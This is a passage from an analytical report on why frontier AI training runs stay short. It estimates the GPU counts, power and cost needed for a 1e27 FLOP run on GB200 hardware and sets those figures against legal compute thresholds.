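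The right-hand column barely changes between 2023 and 2026. The trend implies a run of about 25 days in mid-2020, so frontier runs may have grown from weeks to about three months by 2023 and hardly grown since. If growth resumed now at 1.4x a year, runs of three to four months would reach 8.6 months between early 2029 and early 2030, around the late end of Epoch AI's interval.

Some leading models may not have needed long runs. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes RL. In the worked example, 1e26 FLOP took 90 days on 36,100 H100s. It would take about 33 days on 100,000 at the same efficiency. Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only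 most of the models.

### A test on 95 earlier runs

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tested whether developers choose run lengths the way the economic model assumes. It started with 746 runs from Epoch AI's data and dropped all but 95, mostly because the rest had no recorded length. To match the model, it counted the full purchase price of the GPUs as the cost of a run.

The longest run in the data, from 2019, took 4,320 hours, or six months. It exceeded only the strictest of the model's four limits, 5.4 months, which takes growing budgets into account. But many other theories would also predict that runs stay under ten months, so this is only weak evidence for the model.

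The hardware results are more informative. The average run used a GPU that had been on the market for 2.54 years and offered roughly half the performance per dollar of the best chip available. If developers traded training time against better chips, the longer runs in any given year should have used worse hardware. That pattern appeared only in 2016, for which there were four data points.

The author also found that longer runs got much more compute per dollar, and took this as a sign that developers could have gained by training longer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because compute per dollar is a chip's performance per dollar multiplied by the run length. The run lengths spanned several orders of magnitude, so a strong correlation was almost inevitable. The economic model also predicts that runs much shorter than the best length would gain from more time.

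The author was more than 95% confident that the model does not describe developers' past decisions. That seems right for most of these runs, but the subset of large runs included runs as small as 1e20 FLOP, about 3,000 times less compute than GPT-3 used. Developers may plan more carefully when a run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The average run length in the data did not change over time, but the longest run of each year got longer. Extending that trend gave a longest run of about 6.6 months in 2030. These results are compatible with Epoch AI's finding, which covers only the largest models.

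In a later reply attached to the post, Epoch AI defended the model as an upper limit. It cited run lengths growing about 30% a year across notable models and projected nine-month runs by the end of the decade. It also conceded that developers in practice mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. The two sides therefore disagree less than the post's title suggests, since both consider the limit plausible and neither thinks developers calculate the best run length.

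### GPT-4.5: an estimate with two uncertain terms

Epoch AI has more evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and run length than about its compute. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third-party estimate. It also estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably starting in May 2024 and ending that September.

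The next table gives the compute these ranges imply, at the dense BF16 peak and 90% goodput. The middle column uses the geometric mean of each range.

| MFU | 40,000 H100s, 90 days | 63,000 H100s, 122 days | 100,000 H100s, 165 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.3e25 | 1.8e26 | 3.8e26 |
| 40% | 1.1e26 | 2.4e26 | 5.1e26 |
| 50% | 1.4e26 | 3.0e26 | 6.3e26 |

The lowest and highest compute estimates differ by a factor of 7.6, but this exaggerates the uncertainty. Epoch AI's figures are 10th and 90th percentiles, and the smallest cluster, the shortest run and the lowest utilization are unlikely to occur together. If the three errors are independent and 30–50% is also an 80% interval for MFU, there is an 80% probability that the compute was between about 1.3e26 and 4.2e26 FLOP, which is still a range of more than a factor of three. More than half of the variance (on a log scale) comes from the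 cluster size and about a quarter from the run length, so a better count of the chips would improve the estimate most.

### GPT-5: less compute, but not less work

GPT-5, OpenAI's next main model after GPT-4.5, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI inferred the reasons for OpenAI's choices from outside the company.

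Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New RL methods then made additional post-training unusually productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of RL could match one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training using older methods.

This makes a smaller model attractive, and Epoch AI gives several reasons why OpenAI didn't instead apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 or use the savings for much more RL. RL at a new scale needs many trial runs, which take longer with a larger model because it works through the practice tasks more slowly. Developers also have to design and collect those tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

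If this account is right, more chips would not have shortened all of the work. One estimate cited by Epoch AI is that developers increase RL compute tenfold every four months, limited partly by how quickly they can build tasks. At that rate, a developer whose RL stage uses 1% as much compute as pre-training would need eight months to make the two equal. Dividing the RL compute by the cluster's speed therefore gives only a minimum time for the stage, which may take much longer.

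GPT-5's smaller final run also doesn't mean that OpenAI spent less on developing it. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025.

### Why not train for longer?

In the statements below, developers don't explain why a run lasted three months rather than eight. The reasons have to be inferred, and some have much better support than others.

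**Outdated algorithms.** A developer who starts a long run commits to methods that may soon be obsolete. OpenAI recently published the pre-training losses of 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the later rate, the loss falls as much in six months as it previously did in three and a half years.

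Larger runs also reduce the loss, so not all of that came from better algorithms. gw attributes the jump to two years of research that reached a finished model all at once, and to computing capacity that OpenAI had not yet used for pre-training. McCandlish likewise credits algorithms for much of the recent progress at the frontier. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that new methods in 2026 tripled the effective compute of pre-training. If so, three months with the new methods would match nine months with the old ones on the same cluster.

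A jump like this is a good reason not to start a nine-month run just before it, but developers can't schedule runs around jumps they don't foresee. At the average rates used in the 2025 update, a three-month run is too short. Obsolescence therefore explains the upper limit on run length better than the usual length.

Extending a run delays the model's release, and each extra month of training improves the model less than the one before. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, in which loss falls with roughly the 0.05th power of compute, extending a run from three months to four reduces the loss by 1.4%, while going from eight to nine reduces it by only 0.6%. The harm from a month's delay doesn't shrink in the same way, and it may grow if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime.

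This would keep runs short even if algorithms stopped improving. Epoch AI gave this as the reason in its reply to the 2023 critique, and it fits Epoch's account of GPT-5. But direct evidence is lacking, because outsiders don't know how many customers a developer expects to lose in a month.

**Discovering a bad recipe late.** Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that he had thought Meta's Llama 4 was on track but found it was not (reported by 龙 in *扎克伯格谈Muse*). He blamed how he had organized the team, not the length of the run, so the case shows only that a large developer can be badly surprised.

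A failed run of 1e26 FLOP wastes the same number of chip-days whether it lasted three months or nine, but the longer one sets the developer back six more months. If the problem shows up in the training loss, engineers can limit the waste by restarting from an earlier checkpoint with different settings. Checkpoints help less if the problem appears only after RL, when pre-training has finished.

Developers try to find problems before a long run starts. *Turning compute into intelligence*, an Air Street Press interview with an Anthropic researcher, describes how promising experiments go to the people who decide on the big runs, to reduce uncertainty before they commit the compute. Testing a recipe at small scale makes a long run safer, so the risk of such problems probably matters most when a developer has changed a lot since its last model.

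**Chips for other work.** Developers need chips for experiments and for serving customers. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on computing for its users and, by Epoch AI's estimate, $5 billion on research and development. At $2 per H100-hour, the middle case for GPT-4.5 would cost about $370 million, or 7% of the research and development spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list other uses of that money, including experiments, synthetic data and models that developers never release.

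A shortage of chips is normally a reason to use fewer of them for longer, since a run with fixed compute uses about the same number of chip-days at any length. The need to free up chips therefore doesn't readily explain why developers keep runs short. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000. At the efficiency of the worked example, 200,000 H100s would take 163 days to complete that run. Finishing in 90 days would require 361,000, nearly three quarters of the fleet. According to the article, the chip shortage contributed to a pause in the growth of pre-training.

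Competition for chips therefore explains why runs are smaller than they could be, but not why they are short, except when a developer has only one cluster large enough for full-scale tests. In that case, a nine-month run would keep the next model's researchers off the cluster for nine months. Outsiders can't tell how common this is. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company now measures and reports, and similar reports from other developers could help outsiders find out.

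**Time for RL and testing.** *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes RL as the stage that teaches a model to write code, solve science problems and be a helpful and harmless assistant. The gains can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and credits RL with much of the difference.

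A developer with a release date nine months away may therefore get a better model from four months of pre-training and five of RL and testing than from eight and one. These numbers are only illustrative, but this explanation has better support than the others because developers describe RL as a separate stage that matters a great deal. The need to leave time for RL and testing and the disadvantages of a late release are probably the main reasons developers keep pre-training short.

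### One run is not a whole project

In an interview translated in 虎嗅's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that training a frontier model takes many months from beginning to end. That includes building the software, preparing the data, pre-training, setting up the systems for post-training, and post-training itself. When C is the pre-training compute, only the time spent on pre-training belongs in the sizing equation.

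News reports often quote a single duration without saying what it covers. The seven months in the headline of the Wang interview is how long Meta spent turning a prototype of its assistant Muse into a product, so using it as T for a training run would be a mistake. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's likely end date for the run is about five months before the release, a gap roughly as long as the run itself.

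Building the cluster can take longer than either. Epoch AI defines lead time as the period from planning a new model to deploying it, and estimates how much each kind of investment adds to it.

| What the developer needs | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | about 0 years |
| Purchased GPUs, in the tens of thousands | about 0.5 years |
| A new data center | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
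| A new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

xAI finished its Colossus cluster in 122 days, but that was exceptional. If a developer waits two years for a building, a three-month run takes 27 months from start to finish. Extending the run to six months could halve the number of chips needed and perhaps make the new building unnecessary. The preference for short runs is therefore harder to explain at the largest scale, unless the developer wants the building for other purposes anyway.

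### Where does a run begin and end?

The length of a run is easy to define when a developer trains a model once from random parameters and releases it, but many developers now train in stages. Meta and DeepSeek both added long-context training near or after the end of pre-training. A developer can also train a finished base model on more text and release it again.

Nesov thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic continue pre-training models after releasing a version of them. He guesses from the pattern of their published losses that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with further pre-training, and that some Claude Opus models are successive checkpoints of the same run. Neither company's loss curve proves this, because a new model trained with better methods could have a similar loss.

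Suppose a developer pre-trains a model for 90 days and releases it after RL. The developer then pre-trains the same parameters for another 60 days, does 60 days of RL, and releases a second model. The second model's run length is 60 days if only the new pre-training counts, 150 days if the original pre-training also counts, and 210 days if its own RL counts too. The second release would come about four months after the first.

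Any of these lengths can be useful, but the compute C has to cover the same training stages as the run length T. Suppose the second model took 1e26 FLOP in total, including 2e25 in a 30-day final stage. At the efficiency of the worked example, that stage needed about 21,700 H100s. Dividing the full 1e26 by 30 days would incorrectly give 108,000.

Continued training also weakens some of the arguments for short runs. A developer can release a checkpoint after three months and keep training, adopting new data and some new methods along the way, so a long run need not delay release. If such extensions are common, developers may be training the same parameters for much longer than the three to four months that outsiders assign to a run, and the apparent halt in the trend would partly reflect how outsiders measure run length.

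### If run length stops growing

Training compute can grow through more chips, faster chips, better utilization, higher goodput or a longer run. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but the share depends on the period and the growth rate. For the models with the most training compute, Epoch AI estimates that compute grew 5x a year. An increase in run length of 1.4x a year accounts for only about a fifth of that growth on a log scale, but would account for a third if compute grew 2.7x a year.

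If runs stop getting longer, a developer who wants to keep increasing compute by 5x a year has to increase the cluster's useful speed by 5x a year. While runs were getting longer, the cluster's useful speed had to grow only 3.6x a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year.

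The next table shows how much training compute would grow at these rates if utilization and goodput stayed constant.

| Cluster growth | Run length | Compute growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as the largest site | Growing 1.4x a year | 4.6x | 97x |
| As fast as the largest site | Constant | 3.3x | 35x |
| As fast as worldwide chip sales | Constant | 2.5x | 16x |

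Growth in the first row is close to the historical 5x. In the second, a constant run length leaves the developer with 2.7 times less training compute after three years than in the first. Larger clusters tend to have lower goodput, so real growth would be somewhat slower in all three cases.

Developers could respond by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several sites. Leading companies can also keep growing faster than the chip market for a while. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, but their growth will depend more on total chip production as their share increases, as Epoch AI points out. Longer lead times would slow expansion, because Epoch AI expects every tenfold increase in computing capacity to add about a year between planning and deployment.

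A developer can also assign more of its existing chips to the final run. Epoch AI thought this could sustain growth of 5x a year in training compute for one or two more years, even if total capacity grew more slowly. If current runs last only three to four months, extending them to 8.6 months would provide 2.2 to 2.9 times as much compute from the same cluster, but a developer can do that only once.

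## Sizing a cluster with 2026 hardware

A training budget of 1e27 FLOP is about 26 times what Llama 3 405B took. By the rule of six, it would be enough to train a model with 2 trillion active parameters on 83 trillion tokens of text. Suppose a developer wants to pre-train this model in 90 days on NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 racks.

Each GPU in these racks has a dense peak of 2.5 petaFLOP/s in BF16, and SemiAnalysis lists dense rates of 5 petaFLOP/s in FP8 and 10 in FP4. NVIDIA's table lists the same BF16 and FP8 rates for the newer GB300, so choosing it would not change the number of GPUs needed for a 16-bit or 8-bit run.

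With an MFU of 40% and the 85% goodput that Meta reported for Prometheus, each GPU averages

2.5e15 × 0.40 × 0.85 = 8.5e14 useful operations per second

and the run needs

1e27 / (8.5e14 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 151,300 working GPUs

If eight of the 72 GPUs in every rack are spares, as at Meta, the developer has to install about 170,200 GPUs, or 2,364 racks. The same job would take about 382,400 working H100s.

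An order for "GB200s" is ambiguous because GB200 is properly the name of the two-GPU superchip. According to the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's database of AI data centers, industry sources who write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

SK Telecom measured a 2.6x gain from H200s to B200s, which is close to the ratio of the GB200's peak to the H100's and is a safer basis for a plan than NVIDIA's marketing figure. NVIDIA projects that GB200 racks train a sparse model with 1.8 trillion parameters four times as fast as the same number of H100s (about 32,800), which would reduce the count to about 95,600. But the GB200's peak is only 2.5 times the H100's in both BF16 and FP8, so the rest of the speedup would have to come from higher utilization or from comparing different number formats.

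### Other run lengths and 8-bit arithmetic

Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. The table shows the effect of a 10.6% speedup, which SK Telecom measured when it switched to FP8.

| Run length | Working GPUs, BF16 | Installed GPUs, BF16 | Working GPUs, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 302,600 | 340,400 | 273,600 |
| 90 days | 151,300 | 170,200 | 136,800 |
| 180 days | 75,600 | 85,100 | 68,400 |

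A developer with a better network might get a larger speedup. With a 30% speedup, the 90-day run would need 116,400 GPUs. Combining the FP8 peak with a 16-bit MFU of 40% would wrongly halve the count to 75,600, the same error as in the DeepSeek-V3 example. If the 40% comes from an FP8 run measured against the BF16 peak, it already includes the speedup, which should not be applied again.

The 45-day row is optimistic because it keeps goodput at 85%. At Prometheus's rate of one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, 151,300 GPUs would have one every 19 minutes, and at 85% goodput each interruption can waste the equivalent of 2.8 minutes of the whole cluster's time. With 302,600 GPUs, interruptions would come every nine minutes. If each still wasted 2.8 minutes, goodput would drop to 70%. Adding GPUs to compensate would bring more interruptions, so on this assumption no number of GPUs could quite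 finish the run in 45 days.

A 45-day run can keep goodput near 85% only if the developer's software limits each failure to stopping a single copy of the model. The 180-day run would have goodput of about 93% at 2.8 minutes per interruption, and 69,000 working GPUs would be enough even in BF16.

### Low, central and high cases

Published results for Blackwell, the GPU generation that includes the GB200, are worse than the central assumptions. The Beam model reached 18–21% of the BF16 peak on B300s, and A.X K2 averaged 21% on B200s. Both projects were much smaller than this one, and a frontier developer can assign more engineers to improving efficiency, but a plan should allow for similar results.

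| Case | MFU | Goodput | Working GPUs | Installed GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 90% | 114,300 | 128,600 |
| Central | 40% | 85% | 151,300 | 170,200 |
| High | 25% | 80% | 257,200 | 289,400 |

The high count is 2.25 times the low one. MFU accounts for a factor of 2 and goodput for only 1.125, so MFU contributes about 85% of the spread on a log scale. The peak rate is known and the developer chooses the compute and the run length, so these add no uncertainty to the plan. An outsider estimating a developer's cluster would usually know much less about the compute, which could then add more uncertainty than MFU.

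If a developer built the central cluster but got the high case's efficiency, the run would take 153 days instead of 90. With the low case's efficiency, it would take 68 days. Benchmarking the model on a few thousand GPUs before ordering the rest would remove much of this uncertainty. Some would remain because the full cluster will have slower communication and more failures than the test.

### From GPUs to megawatts

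A site's power supply has to cover much more than the GPUs. Each GPU in a GB200 rack uses up to 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to get IT power, which also includes CPUs, memory, networking and other computing equipment. That factor is the product of about 1.53 for the rest of the server and 1.14 for equipment outside it.

Besides powering the IT equipment, a site needs power for cooling and to cover losses in the power supply. Epoch AI calls the ratio of a site's total power capacity to its IT capacity "peak PUE" (power usage effectiveness). It assumes 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence for a site.

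| What the power covers | Kilowatts per GPU | Megawatts for 170,200 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs alone | 1.20 | 204 |
| Complete servers | 1.83 | 312 |
| All IT equipment | 2.09 | 355 |
| Whole site, peak PUE of 1.2 | 2.51 | 426 |
| Whole site, peak PUE of 1.4 | 2.92 | 498 |

A planner who counted only the GPUs' power would ask the utility for less than half the power the site needs. The table may slightly overstate the load because idle spares use little power. Without the spares, IT power would be 316 megawatts.

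At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the 355-megawatt cluster would cost about $13.5 billion, including $9.2 billion for servers and networks. The low and high cases would cost $10 billion and $23 billion, so a wrong guess about MFU can cost a developer several billion dollars.

Electricity adds far less to the cost. In its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed that a cluster's average power draw during training is about three quarters of its peak. At that ratio and a PUE of 1.2, the 151,300 working GPUs would use about 614 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. That would cost between $49 million and $123 million at the $0.08 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI used.

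The H100 version would need more power as well as more chips. Epoch AI's Grok 4 calculation uses 700 watts per H100 and multiplies by 2.03 to account for other hardware. For 382,400 GPUs, that gives 543 megawatts of IT power, compared with 316 for the GB200s. By these figures, the GB200s perform about 1.7x as many training operations per watt. (Epoch AI used a factor of 1.82 for its older cluster database, which would give 487 megawatts for the H100s.) NVIDIA's often-quoted 25x advantage is a projection for generating text under particular conditions and has little bearing on a pre-training run.

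### Adding a reinforcement learning stage

In RL, the model generates attempts at tasks, and the developer then updates its parameters according to how the attempts scored. The update resembles pre-training because the complete text of every attempt already exists, so the GPUs can process all its tokens in parallel. Generation is slower because the model has to finish each token before starting the next.

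For every new token, the GPUs have to read the active parameters from memory. A GB200's GPU reads 8 terabytes per second and has an FP8 peak of 5 petaFLOP/s, so it can perform 625 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. An 8-bit parameter takes one byte and requires two operations per token, so a GPU generating a single attempt would reach at most 0.3% of its peak.

Generating many attempts at once helps because the GPU can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. Arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters at about 313 attempts, or about 10,000 in a sparse model whose experts each receive one token in 32. But each attempt also needs its own stored record of earlier tokens for the attention step, which the GPU must read again for every new token. Long attempts can fill the memory before there are enough of them to keep the arithmetic units busy.

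The GB200 rack connects 72 GPUs with fast links, so it can spread a sparse model's experts over dozens of GPUs without using the slower network between racks, as SemiAnalysis notes. A GPU's peak rate doesn't reflect this advantage. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes an index that also takes memory and links between chips into account. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6x. New hardware may therefore speed up generation in RL more than it speeds up pre-training.

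Suppose the developer has 120 days for both stages and wants the model to generate 10 trillion tokens of attempts, all of which are used in updates. With 2 trillion active parameters, generating a token takes 4 trillion operations and training on it takes 12 trillion. The RL utilization figures below are assumptions, since developers rarely publish them. The 90% goodput is the lower limit that Lee and colleagues give for RL on Prometheus.

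| Work | FLOP | Utilization | Goodput | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1e27 | 40% | 85% | 13.6 million |
| Generating attempts | 4e25 | 5% | 90% | 4.1 million |
| Updating the model | 1.2e26 | 30% | 90% | 2.1 million |

The total is 19.8 million GPU-days, so the developer needs

19.8 million / 120 ≈ 165,000 working GPUs

Pre-training would take 83 days and RL 37. Generation makes up 3% of the operations but 21% of the GPU-days. Applying 40% MFU and 85% goodput to the total operations would give 131,600 GPUs, a fifth fewer than the run needs.

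The GPU count is sensitive to the assumption that generation reaches 5% of peak. At 2.5%, the project would need 199,000 GPUs. The number of RL tokens is even less certain. With 50 trillion instead of 10 trillion, RL would take more than twice as many GPU-days as pre-training.

During the RL stage, the developer could have two thirds of the GPUs generate attempts while the rest update the model. That keeps both groups busy, but the attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model. Waiting for every attempt to finish before each update avoids this but leaves many GPUs idle during the longest attempts.

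More GPUs cannot speed up a single attempt much. At 50 milliseconds per token, the speed NVIDIA assumes in its inference comparison, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 83 minutes. If every update had to wait for attempts of that length, a 37-day run would allow only about 650 updates. Tasks that involve running software or laboratory equipment could take longer. The GPU-day calculation gives the cluster size needed for the work, but the developer also has to check that the planned updates fit in the time available.

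### Which existing sites could do it

Epoch AI measures data centers in H100-equivalents, based on dense 8-bit peak rates. One GB200 GPU counts as about 2.53 H100s, so the 170,200 installed GPUs in the central case are equivalent to about 430,000 H100s. At least five sites are larger, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. The last column assumes that a site is used only for the training run, keeps a ninth of its chips as spares, and reaches 40% MFU and 85% goodput.

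| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | Days for 1e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 26 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 38 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 47 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 | 676 MW | 50 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 636 MW | 50 |

The shortest times are the least realistic, for the same reasons as the 45-day version of the run. New Carlisle also uses Amazon's own chips, whose utilization may differ.

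Sites of this size are recent. In December 2025, New Carlisle became the first to pass 430,000 H100-equivalents, according to the dates in Epoch AI's history of the largest data centers. Fairwater Atlanta had enough GPUs for the working cluster two months earlier, but almost no spares.

### GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 GPUs

OpenAI has come fairly close to the central case. In September, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs and that 400,000 more were coming (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*, 2026). OpenAI said the training run was its largest and took place at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

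Jensen Huang's figure of 100,000 for OpenAI's latest training run refers to GPUs, not to server racks, as PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) interprets it. The same article quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as calling it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". Power use also rules out racks, because 100,000 racks with 72 GPUs each would need about 15 gigawatts of IT power, nearly as much as all 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database combined.

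Neither Huang nor Brockman gave a run length or utilization in these statements, so the chip count sets only an upper limit on the run's compute.

| Run length | 100,000 GPUs at 40% MFU and 85% goodput | 100,000 GPUs at constant BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.2e26 FLOP | 6.5e26 FLOP |
| 90 days | 6.6e26 FLOP | 1.9e27 FLOP |
| 180 days | 1.3e27 FLOP | 3.9e27 FLOP |

The right-hand column is a ceiling for exactly 100,000 GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic, and FP8 would double it. "More than 100,000" could mean 101,000 or 150,000, and OpenAI may not have used all of them for the whole run. The middle column shows what an ordinary run would achieve, but it is not an estimate of Astra's compute.

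The site's growth makes the longest run less likely. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene had 250,000 H100-equivalents, or about 99,000 GB200 GPUs, from December 2025 until at least late March 2026, and about twice as many by late May. If the run needed the larger site from the start, it began no earlier than late March. OpenAI presented the model on September 3, at most 163 days later, and needed some of that time for testing. But the estimate of 99,000 GPUs is too rough to exclude a start in December, because the site would have had more than 100,000 if the estimate is even slightly low.

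### The largest run with a public estimate

Epoch AI's overview lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. Parts of the overview are out of date, since it puts the largest data center at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, less than half the figure for Colossus 2 on the newer data center page. At the central case's efficiency, 100,000 GB200 GPUs would pass 5e26 FLOP after 68 days, so Astra may well have used more compute than Grok 4.

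The Grok 4 estimate itself is hard to reconcile with ordinary 16-bit training. Epoch AI puts the run at 246 million H100-hours. Dividing the compute by the hours gives

5e26 / (246e6 × 3,600) ≈ 565 teraFLOP/s per GPU

That is 57% of the H100's dense BF16 peak, including any stoppages, whereas Llama 3 averaged 35%. At the central case's 34%, the same GPU-hours would give only 3.0e26 FLOP. Extensive use of FP8 could explain part of the difference, but Epoch AI says that both figures depend largely on vague public statements by xAI, so one of them may be wrong.

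### Checking "23 GPT-4 runs a month"

In December 2025, Lee calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's run reportedly took. He based the figure on 16-bit performance but did not state a utilization.

The site's capacity gives an estimate of the utilization. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the site at 388,000 H100-equivalents and 321 megawatts of IT power at that time. Running constantly at their peak 16-bit rate, that many H100s would perform about 1.0e27 operations in a month, enough for 48 runs of 2.1e25 FLOP. A figure of 23 runs a month therefore implies a utilization of about 48%, if Epoch AI has not changed its capacity estimate since.

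That is high for an average that includes stoppages. At the central case's 34%, the site could have completed about 16 GPT-4-sized runs a month. Microsoft has since opened two more buildings, which roughly doubled the site's capacity, to about 32 runs a month. The runs would be separate and simultaneous, each on about 9,500 GPUs. The figure doesn't mean that the whole site could train one GPT-4 in a day, because a model that small would run into the limits on batch size and communication.

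The 388,000 H100-equivalents on the same page correspond to about 153,600 GB200 GPUs. Dividing 321 megawatts among them gives 2.09 kilowatts each, which matches the table above. This confirms only the arithmetic, because Epoch AI probably used the same formula to calculate the number of GPUs from the power.

### Legal thresholds as cluster time

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a training compute threshold of 1e26 FLOP, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold. Dividing a threshold by a cluster's useful speed gives the time a run would take to reach it.

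| Cluster | Time to 1e25 FLOP | Time to 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's reported 25,000 A100s | 44 days | 436 days |
| Llama 3's 16,384 H100s | 21 days | 207 days |
| 100,000 GB200 GPUs | 33 hours | 14 days |
| Central case, 151,300 GB200 GPUs | 22 hours | 9 days |

GPT-4 would have passed the EU threshold about halfway through its training. The central case passes it on the first day and ends at 100 times the threshold. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, so the duty would arise long before a run like this is finished.

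Much smaller clusters can also reach these thresholds. In 90 days, about 1,500 working GB200 GPUs reach 1e25 FLOP, and they fit in 24 racks with eight spare GPUs per rack. Reaching 1e26 takes about 15,100 working GPUs in 237 racks. RL can also bring a model over the threshold, because SB 53 counts fine-tuning and RL along with the original training run.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data above 1e26 FLOP. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below 1e26, which suggests the count may be growing more slowly than the hardware would allow.

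President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting thresholds for both models and clusters. The model threshold was 1e26 operations of training compute, so it applied only once somebody trained a large enough model. Companies also had to report large clusters, including their location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, had fast connections, and had a theoretical maximum of at least 1e20 operations per second.

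At its theoretical maximum, a cluster of 1e20 FLOP/s performs 1e26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At 34% of that rate, it takes 34 days. The cluster rule would therefore have let the government identify, before training began, who could train a reportable model within about a month. Because the rule used the theoretical maximum, it also avoided utilization, the most uncertain term in the sizing equation.

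But the peak rate depends on the number format, which the cluster threshold did not specify. Reaching 1e20 operations per second takes 40,000 GB200 GPUs in dense BF16, 20,000 in dense FP8, and only 5,000, or about 70 racks, using NVIDIA's sparse FP4 figure. The cluster size at which a company had to report could therefore have varied by a factor of eight, depending on the format used.

Colossus 1 was the first site in Epoch AI's historical data to come close to the threshold, read as dense BF16 performance. It had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, almost a year after the order. Two years later, the central case has a peak of 3.8e20 FLOP/s, nearly four times the threshold. A GB200 cluster at the threshold would need only about 84 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI warns that its search, which relies heavily on satellite images and permits, can miss sites below 100 megawatts, so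 a reporting duty could reveal clusters that outside observers would miss.
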